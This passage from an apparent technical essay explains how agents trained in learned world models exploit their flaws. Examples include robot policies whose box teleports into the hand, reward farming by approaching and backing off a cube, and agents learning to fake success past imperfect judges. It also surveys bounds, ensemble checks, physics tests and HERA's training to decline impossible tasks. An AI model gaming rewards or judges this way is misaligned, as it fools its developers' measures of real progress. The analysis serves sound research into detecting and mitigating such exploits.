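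Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to make cheating harder. Their world model predicts a range of possible next moments, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the program samples from that range.

| Temperature | Score in the imagined game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

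Random play scores 210 in the real game, so agents trained at the two lowest temperatures learned nothing useful. At 0.10 the agent needed no trick, because the imagined monsters never fired, whatever it did. At 1.15 the fireballs were less predictable than real ones, and the agent did better in the real game than in the imagined one. At 1.30 the real score fell to 753, just enough to count as solving the game, but varied less from run to run. A developer who picked the temperature by the imagined score would have chosen 0.10, the worst setting, so this remedy still depends on tests in the real game.

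### A box that jumped into a robot's hand

Much larger world models have the same weakness. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot's policy to lift a box by its handle, using a 1.4-billion-parameter video model that had learned from recordings of the robot. In one run, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid toward it as if pulled by an invisible force.

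The reward model in this experiment scored frames on whether they looked like part of a successful demonstration. A box in a raised hand looks right however it got there, so the model gave a reward even though the physics was wrong.

A policy can also exploit a reward without relying on false physics. In another task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a football goal. Frames that looked like part of the task earned a reward of 1, and frames with the cube in the goal earned 10. One policy, trained with PPO in short episodes, learned to repeatedly approach the cube and back away, which kept earning it rewards of 1.

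### The simulation lemma

A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's score in a world model can be from its score in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate the original version. Each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, and a discount factor g makes later rewards count for less. The most a policy can earn is 1/(1 − g), which is 100 if g is 0.99. The transition error e is the largest L1 distance between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, meaning the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the model's rewards are correct, then

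$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{g\,e}{2(1-g)^2}$$

where V is the policy's expected total reward in reality and V̂ its expected total in the model.

With g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound is 49.5 on a scale of 100. It is the product of three numbers. The first is the probability assigned to wrong next states at each step, which is e/2 = 0.005 because the L1 distance counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. The second is the most reward that a wrong transition can lose, which is all the reward still to come, or g/(1 − g) = 99. The third is the discounted number of steps at which this can happen, which is 1/(1 − g) = 100. A model that assigns 99.5 per cent of the probability correctly at every step could therefore produce an estimate of a policy's value that is wrong by about half the scale.

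This worst case is loose partly because the calculation keeps charging for new wrong turns after a run has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr count each run's departure only once and get

$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{1}{1-g} - \frac{1}{1-g(1-e/2)}$$

which is 33.1 for the same numbers. No general bound can be lower, because they construct an example that reaches it. In reality, the agent stays forever in a state that pays 1. In the model, it has a 0.5 per cent chance at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing and has no way out.

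Few environments are like that. A carrot that lands a centimetre from its predicted position is usually still on the plate, and a model is rarely equally wrong everywhere. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) expresses the value error as a sum over situations, weighting each situation's error by how often the policy reaches it. If the full error occurred in only a tenth of visits, the bound of 49.5 would fall to 4.95.

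Training a policy changes how often it encounters each situation. A video model may be accurate in 99 per cent of the recorded situations, but if the reward is too high in the other 1 per cent, the policy can learn to spend most of its time there.

The lemma also shows why long runs are risky. With g = 0.9, only the next ten steps or so matter much, and the same transition error gives a bound of 0.45 on a scale of 10, or 4.5 per cent instead of 49.5. Reward errors add up more slowly. The full lemma accounts for them by adding the largest reward error divided by 1 − g, so with g = 0.99, an error of 0.01 at every step adds 1 point out of 100. But a judge that passes a complete failure has an error of 1, which makes the bound too large to guarantee anything.

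A developer may care less about exact scores than about which policy is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality. The paper proves that this is true of essentially every imperfect model when the policies can vary continuously, even if the comparison includes only nearly optimal ones. The two policies in such a pair may be almost equally good, so the proof doesn't mean that every world model is useless. A second theorem gives a safe horizon, H, the longest effective run for which no pair can be wrongly ranked by more than c points in both the model and reality:

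$$H = \frac{1 + c + \sqrt{(1-c)^2 + 4c/\delta}}{2}$$

Here δ is the share of probability misplaced at each step. With δ = 0.005 and c = 1, the safe horizon is about 15 steps. Cutting δ to a quarter of that value extends the horizon to only about 29 steps.

### Curricula that favour pleasant surprises

An automatic curriculum can make the agent practise faulty episodes more often. IMAC's replay score counts only positive surprises, and a coin that the world model hallucinates is one. If the coin appears every time, the agent comes to expect it and the score falls, but by then the agent has learned to rely on the coin.

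If the coin appears at random, the average score stays above zero however long the agent trains. Suppose the coin appears in half of the runs and gives a reward of 1. The agent's best prediction is then 0.5, so the surprise is +0.5 when the coin appears and −0.5 when it doesn't. The score sets negative surprises to zero, which makes the average 0.25. For a coin that appears with probability p, the average is p(1 − p), the same quantity that DreamGym uses to choose tasks. Valid episodes score close to zero once the agent has mastered them, so faulty episodes make up a growing share of the high scores as the agent improves.

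How often this happened in IMAC is unknown. The curriculum improved scores in the real games, so faulty episodes can't have dominated it. Still, the episodes that the curriculum ranks highest are a good place to start looking for faults in a world model.

### A judge that is right nine times out of ten

Suppose an agent succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts, and a judge passes 90 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge passes 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. Only 45 of its 140 passes, or 32 per cent, are correct. A pass from the same judge is much more reliable when the agent succeeds more often.

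| Real success rate | Passes per 1,000 attempts | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 | 32% |
| 20% | 260 | 69% |
| 50% | 500 | 90% |

A developer who checks the judge on equal numbers of successes and failures will overestimate how well it will do on hard tasks.

In a test, this judge gives a success rate of 14 per cent when the true rate is 5. A developer who knows the judge's two error rates can correct the average by subtracting the 10 per cent pass rate for failures and dividing by the difference between the pass rates for successes and failures, 90 and 10 per cent, which gives (0.14 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.05. But the developer still can't tell which passes are false. If a training program has the policy imitate the passed attempts, about two-thirds of its examples are failures. When this kind of training barely helped their robot, Sharma and colleagues suggested wrongly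 marked videos as one reason.

Reinforcement learning copes better with random mistakes. If the judge passes 90 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures, and its errors depend on nothing else, a policy with success rate p has an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.8p, so real improvement still raises the reward. Failures that the judge reliably passes are more dangerous. Suppose the agent finds a way to fake success that passes 60 per cent of the time. Genuine attempts earn more than faking only if they succeed more than 62.5 per cent of the time, so training strongly favours faking in an agent that really succeeds only 5 per cent of the time.

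If an agent succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts, and a judge wrongly passes 10 per cent of failures and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of successes, only 32 per cent of the attempts it passes are real successes. To raise that share to 90 per cent without rejecting more successes, the judge could pass only about one failure in 190. A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. If both judges have the original error rates and err independently, requiring both to pass an attempt raises the share to 81 per cent, but rejects 19 per cent of the successes. Two models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so the gain could be much smaller. For generated software, verifiers and replayed reference solutions avoid much of the problem.

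### Measuring where a world model is unreliable

Developers can train several copies of a world model on the same recordings from different random starting points. The copies tend to agree where they have plenty of data and differ where they extrapolate, so disagreement can signal uncertainty. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes how MOReL, a 2020 method, uses this kind of uncertainty to replace highly uncertain steps with a dead end, so the policy has nothing to gain from them.

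A program can treat rewards in a similar way. If one of ten models predicts a reward of 1 and the others predict 0, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives a reward of −0.2, so the agent gains nothing by chasing a coin that appears in only one model. If all ten predict 0.1, the standard deviation is 0 and the reward stays at 0.1.

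Training and running several copies of a large video model to compare their predictions takes a lot of compute. Too strict a threshold on disagreement also rules out the unfamiliar situations that generated tasks were supposed to provide. And disagreement can't reveal an error that all the copies share. Amigo and colleagues looked at a related measure, the ratio of the spread in one model's repeated predictions to the size of its error. It was 0.665 for their large model but only 0.275 for a smaller one, which they describe as "confidently wrong". Policies trained with the smaller model as their simulator failed every attempt at all three real tasks.

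*HaWMPO* (2026) uses a model to give generated video a continuous hallucination score, then uses the score to limit how much bad video affects the policy during training. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* supports such checks but warns that they don't by themselves show that a policy has improved in the real world.

### Shorter runs and fresh recordings

Short runs leave errors less time to build up. *WoVR* (2026) shows robot runs in which a long generated video ends in success although the real attempt failed. It therefore starts the video near a critical moment, such as the point of contact, and in these shorter runs the world model correctly predicted the failure. However, the agent gets less practice at linking the early parts of a task to the result, and someone has to supply suitable starting points. If these come from recordings, the curriculum stays close to the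 recorded situations.

Amigo and colleagues returned to the real robot to run the policies that had exploited the world model. They recorded what happened when the hand closed on nothing and trained the model further on those recordings. They also had a person explore the model with a virtual-reality headset to look for faults. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5. The need for so many rounds suggests that each correction left other faults.

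The final policy lifted the real box in eight of ten attempts, compared with seven for a policy that imitated demonstrations. The paper shows that the old exploits no longer work in the corrected model, but it reports no real-world success rate for a policy trained before the corrections, so the size of the benefit is unclear. This remedy also requires running a known faulty policy on real hardware, which is fairly safe when a robot hand fails to lift a box but unsafe when a car has learned to treat floods as harmless.

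### Testing the physics of video models

Developers can also test a video model before they train agents in it. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a test in which a model continues a recording of a physical event and a program compares the result with what really happened. The comparison can penalise a video that shows a different but equally possible outcome.

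*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests videos without needing a recording, by measuring relationships that any correct video must satisfy. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance R = v²/g and rises to a height H = v²/(4g), where g is now the acceleration due to gravity. H/R is therefore one quarter whatever the speed, and a program can measure both H and R in pixels. Other tests check whether two pendulums of equal length swing in step, and whether a wheel's rotation matches the distance it rolls.

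The researchers used eight models to generate 1,280 videos covering 40 such tasks. The best model scored 57.76 out of 100. That score is probably generous, because 15 of the 100 points are for keeping the scene consistent, which a video can do while breaking the physical law being tested. Gao and colleagues don't rely on a general judge to assess the physics because, in an earlier study they cite, GPT-5.5 answered only 64.6 per cent of physics questions about videos correctly, compared with 88.4 per cent of questions about the objects in them.

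In *WorldPhy*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 13 video models generate robot videos from 300 starting images and instructions. They trained a judge model on more than 10,000 human ratings because general models tend to miss violations that are brief or fill only a small part of the frame. The table gives the percentage of videos that passed three of the judge's seven criteria.

| Video model | Followed the instruction | Plausible contact | Plausible support and motion |
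|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 99.0 | 85.1 | 84.7 |
| MiniMax H3 | 98.6 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 |
| Cosmos 3 | 88.7 | 57.9 | 57.2 |

Typical contact faults include an object rising while the gripper holds nothing and an object following the gripper across a gap after release. Of Kling's videos, 14.9 per cent failed the contact test but only 1 per cent failed to follow the instruction. So at least 13.9 per cent showed the robot doing the task by impossible means, and a reward model that checks only the result would pass all of these. For Cosmos 3, the figure is at least 30.8 per cent.

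These results apply most directly to methods like DreamGen, in which a robot imitates generated videos, because the tested models follow text instead of a robot's commands. They don't show whether a model responds correctly to a bad command, which matters more when an agent learns by trial and error. The survey *World Models* notes that better predictions don't always produce a better policy, so a higher physics score doesn't guarantee one.

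### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still save work in testing if the developer measures the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of trials both on a real robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real score is

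$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

where f is a simulated score, Y is the real score in the matching scene, N is the number of extra simulated trials and n the number of pairs. Suppose that 700 simulated trials average 0.50, and that in 60 pairs the real average is 0.62 and the simulated average 0.52. The simulator is 0.10 too low on the pairs, so the estimate is 0.60.

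The correction is less precise when the differences between paired real and simulated scores vary more. If real and simulated scores have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of a real score. The differences therefore vary less than the real scores only if the correlation exceeds 0.5.

The results fit this pattern in tests of two policies that pick up objects and put them on a plate or in a box, with 60 pairs per test. At a correlation of 0.72, the method needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials to match the precision of using real trials alone. At 0.59, it needed over 20 per cent fewer. When the objects started only in easier positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

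The saving is useful but modest. In the first test, the 90 per cent confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16.0 points, which is still too wide to distinguish two similar policies. The extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, so the guarantee behind the interval holds only approximately. Badithela and colleagues used a physics engine and left video models to future work.

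Small samples still tend to miss rare hazards. If a robot does something dangerous in 1 per cent of real trials, 60 trials will more often than not contain no example. The correction also applies only to the policy it was estimated for. If that policy trains further in the same simulator and learns to exploit it, the old pairs no longer measure the bias.

### Teaching agents to decline

The remedies so far try to keep invalid tasks away from the agent or limit the harm they do. Agents also need practice at declining impossible requests, because some will get through anyway and real users make them too. In the audit of 144 generated computer tasks, about 6 per cent were invalid.

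*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) creates impossible tasks on purpose. Its program builds a database with tools and generates a task that a separate agent can complete. It then changes the environment, for instance by removing evidence or a permission, so that the same request becomes impossible. A reviewing model looks for any workaround. Each pair has a possible and an impossible version with identical instructions. An agent that always declines gets every impossible version right but never gets both versions of a pair right.

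HERA improves the harness, the software around the language model, without changing the model's weights. The harness includes prompts, memory, tools and rules for when to stop. Another model analyzes the agent's failures and revises the harness. The same failures guide the creation of new task pairs. A batch of five pairs enters the training set only if the agent wrongly carries on in at least two of the five impossible versions. Over six rounds, the set grew from 20 to 50 pairs.

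The researchers then tested the agent, based on GPT-5.6 Luna, on 60 new pairs. The table gives percentages.

| Version | Declined the impossible task | Completed the feasible task | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 61.7 | 68.3 | 48.3 |
| Original with an instruction to decline when necessary | 68.3 | 63.3 | 46.7 |
| Harness trained on tasks based on the first failures only | 78.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 |
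| Full method | 83.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 |

A simple instruction made the agent more cautious, so it correctly declined four more impossible tasks but completed three fewer feasible ones. The full method improved performance on both impossible and feasible tasks. The evidence that the tasks need to keep adapting is weaker, because the version that used only the original agent's failures got 44 pairs right, compared with 42 for the full method.

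The finished harness also led 19 other language models to correctly decline 15.3 percentage points more of the impossible tasks on average. It roughly doubled the typical cost of a run among the 14 models with cost comparisons. But GPT-5.6 Luna with the finished harness got as many pairs right as GPT-6 Astra with the original one, at about 85 per cent lower cost.
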